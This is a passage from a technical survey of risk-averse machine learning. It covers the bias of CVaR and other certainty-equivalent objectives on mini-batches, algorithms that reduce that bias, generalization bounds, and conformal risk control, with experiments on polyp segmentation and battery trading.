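Patel and Ruszczyński (2026), in *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, treat the average of a risk measure over random batches of a fixed size as the objective itself, so they don't count the bias as an error. This average is coherent if the original measure is, and a single batch gives an unbiased estimate of it, so a developer can keep the batch small. They use the expected largest loss in the batch. For batches of two, this equals the mean plus half the average gap between two random losses, which for Model A is 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96.

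For a batch of n examples, plug-in CVaR equals the largest loss in the batch whenever αn is at most 1, because the worst fraction α is then no more than one example. In batches of five at α = 0.2, an example at quantile s of the loss distribution has an expected weight of 5s⁴, which is close to 5 for the worst examples and 0.31 for the median one. True CVaR would usually give the median example no weight. Small batches therefore lower CVaR on average and also smooth it, by spreading some of the weight to examples outside the worst fraction α of the distribution.

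Mini-batches also limit how small α can usefully be. With batches of 64, every α below 1/64 gives the same objective, the expected value of the largest loss in a batch, so lowering α from 0.015 to 0.001 does not change the objective.

### Growing batches: the OCE-SG algorithm

The direct remedy for the bias is a larger batch. *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* uses this remedy in an algorithm called OCE-SG (SG for stochastic gradient), whose k-th step is as follows.

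1. Draw m_k examples and compute their losses.
2. Find the batch's threshold by bisection, as the point where the average slope φ'(L − λ) crosses 1.
3. Multiply each example's gradient by its slope and average the results.
4. Move the parameters against this average. If they leave the allowed set, such as portfolio weights that sum to 1, move them to the nearest allowed point.

The bisection can stop early with little error. If the threshold is within δ of the best one and the average slope is within ε of 1, the value is off by at most δε. The printed pseudocode swaps the two intervals from which the search can start, so it would run forever unless the answer were zero. Starting from the smallest and largest loss in the batch avoids this. For CVaR, sorting the losses is safer than bisection, because the average slope jumps at each loss and may never come close to 1.

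If individual gradients are bounded and the weights have bounded variance, the mean squared error of the estimated gradient, including both bias and random noise, is at most a constant divided by the batch size m_k. OCE-SG therefore uses k examples at step k, so that the error shrinks towards zero during training. The guarantees come in three versions. An objective is strongly convex if it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction, and β is the fastest rate at which the objective's gradient can change.

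| Objective | Step size | Quantity that the theorem bounds | Order after n steps | Order in examples used, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | c/k | squared distance from the best parameters | 1/n | S^(−1/2) |
| Convex | 1/(β√k) | excess OCE of the averaged parameters | 1/√n | S^(−1/4) |
| Non-convex | 1/(β√k) | smallest squared gradient so far | 1/√n | S^(−1/4) |

The last column shows how growing batches increase the number of examples needed. After n steps the algorithm has used S = 1 + 2 + … + n examples, or about n²/2, so n is about √(2S) and 1/√n is about (2S)^(−1/4). Halving the bound in the convex case therefore takes four times as many steps and sixteen times as many examples. A run of 1,000 steps uses about 500,000 examples, and reducing the bound to a tenth of its value would take 100,000 steps and about five billion examples. The "constants" in the convex and non-convex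 theorems also contain ln n and its square, which the listed rates leave out.

The proofs contain two errors. They take β from the individual losses, relying on the lemma that fails because the OCE has curvature of its own. The step sizes must instead use the OCE's larger β. The proof for the non-convex case also uses an inequality that holds only for convex functions. The rate still holds, at least when the parameters are unconstrained, because it also follows from a standard argument that tracks the objective's value from step to step. The same argument gives a better bound with a constant step size, since the growing batches already reduce the noise and the steps don't need to shrink too. The bound on the squared gradient then improves to order (log n)/n, which is close to S^(−1/2).

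Only one experiment used the growing schedule, with k examples at step k. It searched for the best mix of five simulated assets under entropic risk for 500 steps, and over 20 runs the portfolios converged to the known solution. The classifiers trained on fixed batches of 64, and a regression model used batches of 175. In the analysis, a fixed batch size m leaves an error of order 1/m that more steps do not remove. The stock portfolios used the full dataset at every step, which removes the batch bias.

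### Fixing the threshold or learning it

Another way to avoid the bias is to stop choosing λ from the batch. When λ is fixed, the objective λ + E[φ(L − λ)] is an ordinary average, so even a single example gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient.

The simplest version of this applies to entropic risk. In *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025) consider data that arrive one example at a time, where the tilted loss reduces to ERM. They drop the logarithm and minimise exp(γL)/γ, which is equivalent to fixing λ at zero. This weights each example's gradient by exp(γL). For Model A at γ = 1, the weights are 1.22 on easy examples and 66.7 on hard ones. The OCE's weights, 0.16 and 8.6, are in the same ratio, so on average the step points in the same direction as the OCE's.

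The step is also 7.8 times too long, and this factor depends on the level of the losses. Adding 10 to every loss would multiply the factor by about 22,000. The learning rate, which sets the length of a step, has to compensate. For a line fitted at γ = 0.5, Yıldırım and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for ERM. As training lowers the losses, the weights and steps shrink, so a learning rate that is safe at the start may be very slow later. The tests used two-dimensional synthetic data. In one, a tenth of the stream belonged to a rare class, and training with a tilt of 0.2 caught more of the rare examples but also raised more false alarms.

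A program can instead learn λ along with the model, since training minimizes the OCE objective over both. Each step of this joint descent does the following:

1. Draw a batch of any size and compute the weights φ'(L − λ) at the current λ.
2. Update the parameters with the weighted average of the gradients.
3. Raise λ if the average weight is above 1, and lower it if the average weight is below 1, in proportion to the difference.

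For CVaR at α = 0.2 with one example per step, λ rises by four units after a loss above it and falls by one unit after a loss below it. These movements balance when a fifth of the losses lie above λ. Learning λ adds only one number to store and a learning rate for it.

When the losses are convex in the parameters, the whole problem is convex and the method has a convergence guarantee. According to *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, it needs on the order of 1/(α²ε²) gradient evaluations to come within ε of the lowest CVaR, while ERM needs on the order of 1/ε². At α = 0.05, that is 400 times as many as ERM, but the number doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

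Joint descent is unbiased for the combined objective, but the parameters follow the OCE's gradient only while λ is close to its best value. If the model improves quickly and every loss drops below λ, all the CVaR weights become zero, and the parameters stop changing while λ falls by one unit per step. With an exponential transform, the problem arises when λ is too low. If λ starts at zero and γ = 1, a loss of 20 gets a weight of 485 million. Estimating λ from a large sample before training prevents the worst of these problems.

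### A running average for entropic risk

For the exponential transform, the best threshold is the entropic risk itself, so a program can track it directly. Li and colleagues keep a running estimate R of it, initially computed from the whole training set. Each step has four parts, where b is the share given to new data.

1. Draw a batch and compute its entropic risk, R_B.
2. Replace R with (1/γ) log[(1 − b) exp(γR) + b exp(γR_B)].
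3. Give each example in the batch the weight exp(γ(L − R)).
4. Take a gradient step with these weights.

The second part averages the exponentials and then takes the logarithm. Averaging the batch risks R_B instead would preserve the bias, because the logarithm of a batch's average exp(γL) is biased even though the average is unbiased.

Suppose the running estimate R equals Model A's true entropic risk of 2.05, b is 0.1 and the next batch of ten has no hard example. The plug-in estimate would set the threshold at 0.2 and give each easy example a weight of 1, as ERM does. The running estimate still reflects hard examples from earlier batches and falls only to 1.96, so each easy example gets a weight of 0.17, close to the 0.16 it has in the full gradient.

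R can be out of date, because its older part comes from earlier versions of the model. The theory accounts for this with constants that can grow like exp(2γ) raised to the power of the range of the losses. Model A's losses span a range of 4, which gives a factor of about 3,000 at γ = 1 and nearly nine million at γ = 2. Li and colleagues regard this as a worst case that doesn't describe moderate tilts. Their solvers took at most two to three times as long as ERM in the applications they tried. The proofs also assume two independent batches per step, one for R and one for the gradients, but using the same batch for both worked about as well.

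Tracking R also helps with overflow, which occurs when a number exceeds the largest one the computer can store. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(x) overflows when x passes about 88.7. In half precision the threshold is about 11.1, so at γ = 1 a loss of 12 overflows. A program can avoid this by subtracting the largest exponent before exponentiating and adding it back after taking the logarithm. The weights then depend on L − R instead of L. Because the program updates R with the current batch before computing the weights, no weight can exceed the batch size divided by b, a limit of 100 in the example above. The weights have no such limit when λ is fixed at zero.

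### When few examples carry the gradient

The gradient is still noisy after the bias is removed. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019) attributes the poor performance of joint descent on neural networks to how CVaR uses a batch. Only about a fraction α of the examples contribute, each with a weight of 1/α. At α = 0.05, a batch of 64 has about three useful examples, each with a weight of 20, and a batch of 20 has none 36% of the time.

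An average with unequal weights is about as noisy as a plain average over fewer examples. A common rule of thumb estimates this smaller number by dividing the batch size by the mean of the squared weights. By this rule, a batch of 64 for Model A is equivalent to about 23 examples under CVaR at α = 0.2, about 9 under entropic risk at γ = 1, and about 3 under CVaR at α = 0.05 if no losses are tied. The plug-in estimate sets its threshold from the batch itself, so some examples always fall in the tail, but it still discards most of the batch.

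Curi and colleagues draw hard examples more often instead of giving them larger weights. Their algorithm, Ada-CVaR, keeps a score for each of the N training examples, and all the scores start equal.

1. Convert the scores into sampling probabilities, with none above 1/(αN).
2. Draw an example and take an ordinary, unweighted gradient step on it.
3. Multiply its score by the exponential of a small constant times its loss divided by its probability.

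The cap in the first part is another form of CVaR's cap on the weights. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.2, no example can have a probability above 1/200, five times its share under uniform sampling. To enforce the cap, the algorithm uses the scores to define a distribution over sets of αN examples and then draws one example from such a set. The last part divides by the probability to compensate for observing the losses of some examples less often than others.

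Training starts as ERM and drifts towards CVaR as the scores spread out. Every step uses a full gradient of normal size, which suits standard optimisers, and the method stores one number per training example. Its running time is less clear. The guarantee treats training as a game between the sampler and the model, and the sampler's average disadvantage against the best fixed choice of probabilities is of order √(N log N / T) after T steps. For losses between 0 and 1 and a dataset of 50,000, this bound is uninformative until about 540,000 steps, or eleven passes over the data. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* accordingly estimates that, in the worst case, the method needs about as much computation as taking the whole dataset's gradient at each step, but acknowledges that it does better than joint descent in practice.

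The scores also never fall, because losses are not negative. An example that was hard early in training and is now easy keeps a high probability until the scores of others rise to match. The mini-batch method in *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* can instead hold the sampling distribution fixed for a stretch of training. It keeps the gradient estimate unbiased by correcting each gradient for the difference between that distribution and the desired one.

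### Large-batch accuracy from small batches

Multilevel estimators are designed to achieve the low bias of a large batch without processing one at every step. For Model A at α = 0.2, the expected batch values for sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are 0.60, 0.96, 1.58, 1.90 and 2.11. The value for size 16 is 0.60 plus the four increases between successive sizes, 0.36, 0.62, 0.33 and 0.20. A program can therefore start from the smallest batch and estimate only one randomly chosen increase per step.

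1. Compute the plug-in gradient on a single example.
2. Pick a batch size of 2, 4, 8 or 16, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and draw that many examples.
3. Compute the plug-in gradient on this batch, and subtract the average of the plug-in gradients on its two halves.
4. Divide the difference by the probability of the chosen size, and add it to the gradient from the single example.

The division makes up for the increases that the program did not compute, so its result equals, on average, the expected gradient for batches of sixteen. The program draws an average of five examples in the second part, and would need an average of only eleven to match batches of 1,024.

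*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that an estimator of this kind can minimise the CVaR of convex losses with about 1/(αε²) gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can do better in the worst case. At α = 0.05 this is a twentieth of the number joint descent needs. But in the scheme for 1,024 examples, the largest batch comes up once in 512 steps, and its difference is multiplied by 512. In the experiments, this extra variance made the multilevel estimator worse than plain mini-batches with a well-chosen batch size and learning rate. Both needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than full-batch training.

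The plain version for CVaR is also very easy to program, because it only sorts the batch and trains on its highest losses. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that Kawaguchi and Lu had already proposed this without connecting it to CVaR.

### Extrapolating to very small α

None of these methods helps much when α is so small that the data contain hardly any examples of the tail. With 10,000 simulated losses and α = 0.001, the sample CVaR is the average of the ten largest. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses extreme value theory to estimate the CVaR from a larger number of moderately bad losses. According to this theory, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high cutoff approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This distribution has a scale s and a shape ξ,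 and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. Each training step works as follows.

1. Simulate a set of losses with the current model.
2. Choose a cutoff b below the target quantile, using statistical tests of whether the excesses over b fit a Pareto curve.
3. Compute s and ξ from the mean and variance of the excesses.
4. With p for the share of losses above b, estimate CVaR as

$$b+\frac{s}{1-\xi}\left[1+\frac{(p/\alpha)^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right].$$

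5. Differentiate this expression with respect to the model's parameters, holding b fixed, and take a gradient step. If no cutoff passes the tests, use the ordinary sample CVaR instead.

Suppose the probability of a loss above x is e^(−x), so ξ = 0 and s = 1. The expression in brackets becomes 1 + log(p/α). The cutoff for the worst 5% of losses is b = 3.00, and the formula gives the exact value for the worst 0.1%, 3.00 + 1 + log 50 = 7.91. The estimate uses 500 of the 10,000 losses instead of ten.

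An earlier version of the method estimated the gradient by changing one parameter at a time, which is impractical for a neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin's version computes the whole gradient in one calculation. They tested it on a network that manages the risk of having sold a stock option, which obliges the seller to pay out if the share price ends above a set level. Each day the network chose how many shares to hold, in a simulated market with rare upward jumps. They trained one policy on the sample CVaR of its losses at α = 0.001 and the other on the extrapolated CVaR.

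On 100,000 ordinary price paths the two policies did equally well, with mean losses of −1.31 and 95th percentiles of 6.23 and 6.11. On 3,000 paths chosen because the option's payout was among the largest 0.1%, the mean loss was 17.49 for the policy trained on sample CVaR and 10.03 for the one trained on the extrapolation. The extrapolation policy kept its advantage when the number of training paths fell from 400,000 to 50,000. However, a policy's worst losses need not fall on the paths with the largest payouts, so the comparison on high-payout paths does not measure the CVaR that both policies were trained to minimise. On validation data, that CVaR fell faster and more steadily with extrapolation over the first fifteen or so passes, but after about twenty it was the same for both policies.

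The extrapolation assumes that the very worst losses continue the pattern of the moderately bad ones. This is plausible for market movements, but much less so for a classifier that fails completely on one unusual kind of input, because its ordinary mistakes cannot be used to predict how large that failure would be.

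## What finite data can guarantee

The full training set is a sample, so its OCE is below the true OCE on average, just as a mini-batch's is. Training widens the gap because it selects, from a large set of possible models, one that does well on these particular examples. A learning bound limits this gap for every candidate model at once. Conformal calibration instead takes a finished model and uses fresh data to adjust one of its settings so that the OCE on future cases meets a chosen target.

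### A bound for every candidate model

A flexible set of models is more likely to contain one that fits the training examples by luck. *Rademacher complexity* measures this flexibility with coin tosses. Give each of the n training examples a plus or a minus by tossing a coin, then look for the model whose losses best match the signs, high on the pluses and low on the minuses:

$$\mathfrak{R}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{h}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i\,\ell(h;z_i)\right],$$

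where each ε_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1. A single fixed model scores zero on average, because the coins know nothing about it. The best of 1,000 models scores at most about 0.017 on 50,000 examples. A set of models that can produce any pattern of zeros and ones scores 1/2, which is the maximum.

For losses between 0 and M, Lee and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, every model's sample OCE differs from its true OCE by at most

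$$\mathrm{Lip}(\phi)\left(2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{R}_n]+\frac{M\bigl(2+\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)}\bigr)}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

Lip(φ) is the steepest slope of φ over the possible remainders, which run from −M to M. It appears in the bound because the proof treats each pair of a model and a threshold as a separate candidate. For a fixed pair, the total is an ordinary average, and φ can stretch differences between losses by at most a factor of Lip(φ). Searching over the threshold as well loosens the bound only a little, since the best λ always lies between 0 and M.

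The model with the lowest sample OCE may look better than it is, while the truly best model looks worse than it is. Each error is at most the bound above, so the trained model's true OCE exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most twice that amount:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(\phi)\left(4\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{R}_n]+\frac{2M\bigl(2+\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)}\bigr)}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The next table gives the part that does not depend on complexity, for losses between 0 and 1, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence.

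| Objective | Steepest slope | Non-complexity term |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 | 0.035 |
| Monotone mean-variance, c = 0.5 | 2 | 0.070 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 1 | 2.7 | 0.095 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 5 | 0.18 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 5 | 148 | 5.2 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, an allowance of 0.70 rules out very little, and the bound also adds the complexity term, which is multiplied by 20 too. Reducing the allowance from 0.70 to 0.035 would take 400 times as much data, or 20 million examples. For a network flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels, the complexity is close to 1/2, which makes the bound useless even for the expected loss.

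For CVaR with bounded losses, the factor 1/α is also larger than necessary, at least for a single fixed model. At the best threshold, max(L − λ*, 0)/α is nonzero on at most a fraction α of examples and never exceeds M/α, so its variance is at most M²/α. The average over n examples therefore has a standard error of at most M/√(αn). With α = 0.05 and 50,000 examples, this bound is 0.02M, compared with 0.089M for a full factor of 1/α. The error is about that of an average over the 2,500 examples in the tail. The bound on mini-batch bias in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* has the same form.

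### Guarantees for the average loss

A developer who trains on an OCE to improve average loss needs a guarantee about the expected loss. The simplest one relies on the OCE of a nonnegative loss lying between the mean and Lip(φ) times the mean. But this multiplies the whole guarantee by Lip(φ), which is too loose when some model fits the training data perfectly. That model has zero loss on every example, so it minimises both the mean and the OCE, and the guarantee shouldn't be 20 times worse under a CVaR with Lip(φ) = 20.

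Lee and colleagues get a better result by relating the OCE to the standard deviation σ of the losses:

$$C_\phi\,\sigma^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{OCE}_\phi(L)-\mathbb{E}[L] \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{Lip}(\phi)}{2}\,\sigma.$$

Here C_φ is the smallest value of ψ(t)/t² over the possible remainders t, where ψ is the excess disutility. For CVaR with α at most 1/2, C_φ is 1/M. Model A has a standard deviation of 1.2 and a largest loss of 4.2, so at α = 0.2 the inequality implies that the gap between its CVaR and its mean is between 0.34 and 3.0, and the actual gap is 1.6.

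Setting λ to the mean gives the upper limit. The transform is then at most Lip(φ) times the amount by which a loss exceeds the mean. That amount averages half the mean absolute deviation, and the mean absolute deviation is at most σ, so the gap is at most Lip(φ)σ/2. For CVaR, the gradient weights give a tighter limit. They lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1, so their variance is at most 1/α − 1 and the gap is at most √(1/α − 1) times σ. At α = 0.05, this limit is 4.4σ, compared with 10σ from the first.

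The resulting guarantee compares the trained model ĥ with h*, the model that has the lowest expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\hat h)] \le \mathbb{E}[L(h^*)]+\frac{\mathrm{Lip}(\phi)}{2}\,\sigma(h^*)+4\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{R}_n]+4M\sqrt{\frac{\log(3/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The steepest slope now multiplies only the spread of the best model's losses. If that model fits almost perfectly, the spread is close to zero, and the rest of the bound resembles the usual guarantee for ERM. With the same 50,000 examples, the last term is 0.036.

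The proof mistakenly omits a factor of Lip(φ)/2. When it replaces the sample standard deviation with the true one, it adds a term of up to 2M√(log(3/δ)/n), which should be multiplied by that factor. At α = 0.05 the missing amount is about 0.18. The conclusion still holds for models that fit almost perfectly, because Bernstein's inequality, which is tighter when the variance is small, reduces the correction to about 0.0005 when σ is near zero.

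In one example, training on CVaR even finds the model with the lower mean loss from fewer examples than ERM needs. One model always has a loss of 0.5. The other has a loss of 1 on 55% of examples and 0 on the rest, so its mean loss is 0.55. ERM chooses the wrong model when at most half of the second model's sampled losses are 1 (counting a tie as a mistake), which happens 18% of the time with 100 examples.

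The erratic model's sample CVaR is its share of ones divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. To match or beat the steady model's 0.5, its share of ones must be at most α/2. At α = 0.8, this means at most 40 ones in 100 examples, and the probability of a mistake drops to 0.18%. At α = 0.5, it is about one in a billion. With n examples, the probability of a mistake is at most exp(−2n(0.55 − α/2)²), where α = 1 gives ERM. This bound falls below 1% at about 920 examples for ERM and about 100 for CVaR at α = 0.8.

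CVaR does well here because the model with the lower mean is also the steadier one. If the erratic model instead had a loss of 1 on only 45% of examples, its mean would be the lower of the two, but its CVaR at α = 0.8 would be 0.56, and training on CVaR with 100 examples would select it only 18% of the time. More data would make selecting this lower-mean model even less likely, because its sample CVaR converges to 0.56. The inequality with σ also suggests a simpler objective, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which Lee and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 photographs.

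### Losses with no upper limit

Many losses, including log loss, have no largest value M. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume only that the average of L^p is finite for some p above 1 and at most 2. Leaving aside a logarithm and the complexity of the model set, the trained model's excess CVaR is then of order

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,n^{-(p-1)/p}.$$

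For p = 2 the rate is 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as much data. For p = 1.5 it takes eight times as much, and for p = 1.25 thirty-two times. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor without further assumptions, so the full 1/α is unavoidable here. This differs from the bounded case because a few enormous losses, much rarer than the fraction α, can account for nearly all of the variance.

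Mulumudi and colleagues also cover time series data, if the dependence between distant observations fades quickly. The effective sample size drops from n to about n/log n, so 50,000 observations count as roughly 4,600, ignoring constants. They also show that even if one model clearly has the lowest true CVaR, a single extreme observation can give another model a lower sample CVaR. The probability of this falls as the sample grows, but only as a power of n.

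Entropic risk is finite only when losses have much lighter tails. *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* gives an error bound for it, assuming tails about as light as a normal distribution's. The bound uses √(1 + v) in place of the steepest slope, where v is the variance of the gradient weights. For Model A at γ = 1, the steepest slope over losses from 0 to 4.2 is 67, while √(1 + v) is 2.7. The tradeoff is that the bound on the root-mean-square error shrinks slowly, like n^(−1/4), and applies to one fixed model, not to one chosen by searching over many.

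A negative tilt limits the effect of the tail, because exp(γL) then lies between 0 and 1 however large the loss is. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues use this in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2025) to bound the gap between a model's expected loss and the tilted average of its training losses. Under the same assumption about L^p, the gap shrinks like n^(−(p−1)/p) if the developer moves the tilt towards zero like n^(−1/p). Suppose the mean of the squared loss is at most 1, the sample has 10,000 examples and γ = −0.01. Then, for a fixed model and with 95% confidence, the expected loss exceeds the tilted average by at most 0.11, including 0.01 from the tilt itself.

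A negative tilt gives less weight to high losses, so these results concern the inverted OCE. They provide no evidence in favour of a positive tilt.

### Conformal risk control

For a large neural network, a learning bound is usually too loose to be useful. Conformal risk control avoids this problem by keeping the trained network fixed and adjusting a single setting, s, that makes the system's output more or less conservative. In a tumour detector, s can be the probability above which the system marks a pixel as tumour. With a higher s, the system marks fewer pixels, so it raises fewer false alarms but misses more tumour.

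The developer sets aside N calibration examples that played no part in training and computes the loss L_i(s) on each of them at every setting. The losses must never fall as s rises, and they must stay below a known cap B, which may itself depend on s. For a target ρ, the method chooses the largest s with

$$\frac{1}{N+1}\left(B(s)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_i(s)\right)\le\rho.$$

The expected loss on the next example is then at most ρ for any distribution and any N, with no unknown constants.

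The proof starts with an imaginary developer who can also see the next example's loss, and who chooses the largest setting at which the average of all N + 1 losses is at most ρ. If the examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the next example is equally likely to be any of the N + 1, so its expected loss at that setting is at most ρ. The real developer can't see the next loss and uses the cap in its place. The cap is at least as large as that loss, so the real developer's setting is no larger than the imaginary developer's. A smaller setting never has a higher loss, so the expected loss is still at most ρ.

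With losses capped at 1, a target of 0.05 and 99 calibration examples, the calibration losses can total at most 4, an average of 0.040. With fewer than 19 examples, no setting passes because the cap alone exceeds the total loss allowed. The developer must then use the most cautious setting and know on other grounds that it meets the target.

### From the mean to any OCE

The proof relies on the loss of one example having an expected value equal to the average, so it works for means but not directly for an OCE. *Conformal Risk Training* extends the method by fixing the threshold λ in advance and replacing each loss by

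$$\tilde L_i(s)=\lambda+\phi\bigl(L_i(s)-\lambda\bigr).$$

Since φ is nondecreasing, the transformed loss never falls as s rises, and it is at most λ + φ(B − λ). Ordinary conformal risk control therefore keeps its expected value at or below ρ. This expected value is the OCE's total at one threshold, and the OCE never exceeds its total at any threshold, so the OCE is also at most ρ. The argument applies to every OCE with a nondecreasing transform, which includes monotone mean-variance but excludes the full quadratic.

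The guarantee still holds if λ is poorly chosen, but the system will be more cautious than necessary. The developer cannot use the calibration examples to choose λ, because the transformed losses would then no longer be exchangeable with the transformed loss on the next example. *Conformal Risk Training* recommends using separate data, such as the training set, and choosing the λ that allows the least cautious setting on that data.

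The steepest slope, which made the learning bounds loose, also increases the transformed cap. For CVaR at α = 0.05, the slope is 20, so with a cap of 1 and λ = 0.5, the transformed cap is 0.5 + 20 × 0.5 = 10.5. If the target is 0.6, at least 99 calibration examples are needed before any setting can pass, even when no calibration loss exceeds λ. The expected loss with the same cap and target would need at least one.

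The guarantee covers the combined randomness of the calibration sample and the next example, so an unlucky calibration sample can still lead to a setting whose true CVaR is above the target ρ. But the OCE of pooled losses is never below the average of the separate OCEs, so the true CVaR, averaged over possible calibration samples, is also at most ρ.

For CVaR, the proof still holds when some losses fall as s rises, provided λ is at least as high as the cap at the most cautious setting. A falling loss then starts below λ and stays there, where the CVaR transform is flat, so its transformed loss is constant. The same argument works for any OCE whose transform is flat to the left of zero.

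### Training through the calibration step

A detector trained without regard to the target and calibrated only afterwards may have to mark most of the image as tumour to miss almost none of the tumour. *Conformal Risk Training* therefore puts the calibration inside the training loop.

1. Split the mini-batch into two halves.
2. Calibrate on one half, which gives a setting s(θ) that depends on the model's parameters θ.
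3. Compute the cost the developer wants to reduce, such as false alarms, on the other half at that setting.
4. Differentiate this cost with respect to θ, both directly and through s(θ), and take a gradient step.

Differentiating through s(θ) is the difficult part. In the tumour detector, the share of missed tumour jumps each time s passes the model's output on a tumour pixel. The calibrated setting therefore equals the output on one pixel, and its gradient is that output's gradient. A single pixel's gradient is very noisy, so the program averages the gradients of the pixels with the most similar outputs. The number of pixels it averages is about 0.5% of the number of tumour pixels in the batch. This reduces the noise but may add some bias. When the losses are convex in s, the derivative comes from the optimality conditions of a small convex problem.

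After training, the developer calibrates once more on fresh data. The final guarantee depends only on this calibration, so it holds even if training went badly.

### Segmenting polyps

The first experiment used 2,188 colonoscopy images, from four public datasets, in which experts had marked the polyps (growths that can become cancerous). PraNet, an existing segmentation network, was trained further on 1,450 of the images. The other 738 were split at random ten times into 400 for calibration and 338 for testing. The controlled loss was the share of polyp pixels the system missed, and the drawback was the share of healthy pixels it marked by mistake.

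The experiment compared calibrating the original network, fine-tuning it on the usual cross-entropy loss before calibrating, and conformal risk training. All three kept the average miss rate close to the target, although conformal risk training averaged 10.6% against a target of 10%, a difference within the variation between splits. The table shows the share of healthy pixels marked by mistake.

| Target miss rate | Calibration only | Cross-entropy, then calibration | Conformal risk training |
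|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 81% | 47% |
| 5% | 52% | 58% | 39% |
| 10% | 26% | 29% | 15% |

Further training on cross-entropy made no clear difference, so the improvement came from the change of objective. Conformal risk training made the networks worse by the usual measure, cross-entropy loss, which rose from 2.8 to 11.9 at the 1% target. A system that wrongly marks 47% of healthy tissue is still far from useful to a doctor.

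This experiment controlled an expected loss, the case φ(t) = t, so it supports training through calibration but doesn't test control of tail losses. The 400 calibration images also seem to have been used to decide when to stop training, which strictly violates the guarantee's assumptions, although the effect is probably small.

### Trading with a battery

The second experiment did control CVaR, for a battery operator that buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. A neural network forecast the next day's 24 hourly prices, an optimiser turned the forecast into a trading plan, and a setting s, between 0 and 1, multiplied every trade in the plan. The controlled loss was the money lost in a day. Raising s increases the loss if the plan loses money and the profit if it makes money, so this is the case where some losses rise and others fall.

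The data covered 2,189 days of prices between 2011 and 2016 from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. They included days with extreme prices that earlier work had removed. A random fifth of the days were used for testing, and about 613 of the others for calibration. The targets were average daily losses of 2, 5 and 10 over the worst 10%, 5% or 1% of days.

Average test CVaR stayed below the target for every method. Conformal risk training improved the operator's overall objective (profit minus penalties for battery wear and for leaving the battery too full or too empty) by 7.2% to 22.6% compared with calibration alone. Fine-tuning the forecaster directly on that objective and then calibrating brought no improvement.

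Protecting against the far tail greatly reduced the objective. In a set of runs with a CVaR target of 2, the objective averaged 8.6 when the target covered the worst 10% of days, 4.3 for the worst 5% and 1.8 for the worst 1%. CVaR in those runs was 1.6, 1.6 and 1.3, so they took less risk than the target allowed. Much of the caution at 1% comes from the assumed cap on losses, which was 100 a day for a full-sized plan. With 613 calibration days and λ = 0.8, applying this cap to the unseen day is enough by itself to hold the battery to about 8% of its planned trades. More calibration data would relax this limit, and *Conformal Risk Training* found that larger calibration sets gave better results, with diminishing returns.

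The cap of 100 comes from observations on the training and validation days, so the guarantee would fail if a future day could lose more. The test of the worst 1% of days also uses little data, because only four or five of the about 438 test days fall in that group.

According to *Conformal Risk Training*, the results are not very sensitive to λ, since they barely changed when λ moved by up to 50%. But the chosen λ was 0.1 or less in six of the nine combinations of target and tail, so in those cases a 50% change moved λ by at most 0.05. Larger absolute changes had a larger effect. With a target of 2 and the worst 10% of days, the value fell from 8.6 at λ = 0 to 6.8 at λ = 1 and 0.7 at λ = 2.

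### When the assumptions fail

Conformal control of an OCE requires exchangeable examples and losses with a known upper bound. Apart from the exception for CVaR, it also requires that losses never fall as the setting rises. The method uses the upper bound in place of the unseen loss, so no setting passes without one.

If losses can go up and down with the setting, a more cautious choice may be worse than a bolder one, and the last step of the proof fails. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, do without this assumption by aiming for a different kind of guarantee, one that holds with high probability over the calibration sample. They take a list of K candidate thresholds and work out, for each one, the actions that the model predicts will minimise the average of φ(L − λ). On N independent calibration examples,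 they then compute

$$\lambda+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(L_i-\lambda)+B_\phi\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where B_φ is a cap on the transformed values, which must also be nonnegative. With probability at least 1 − δ, this exceeds the true OCE for every candidate simultaneously, so the developer may choose the threshold on the calibration data itself.

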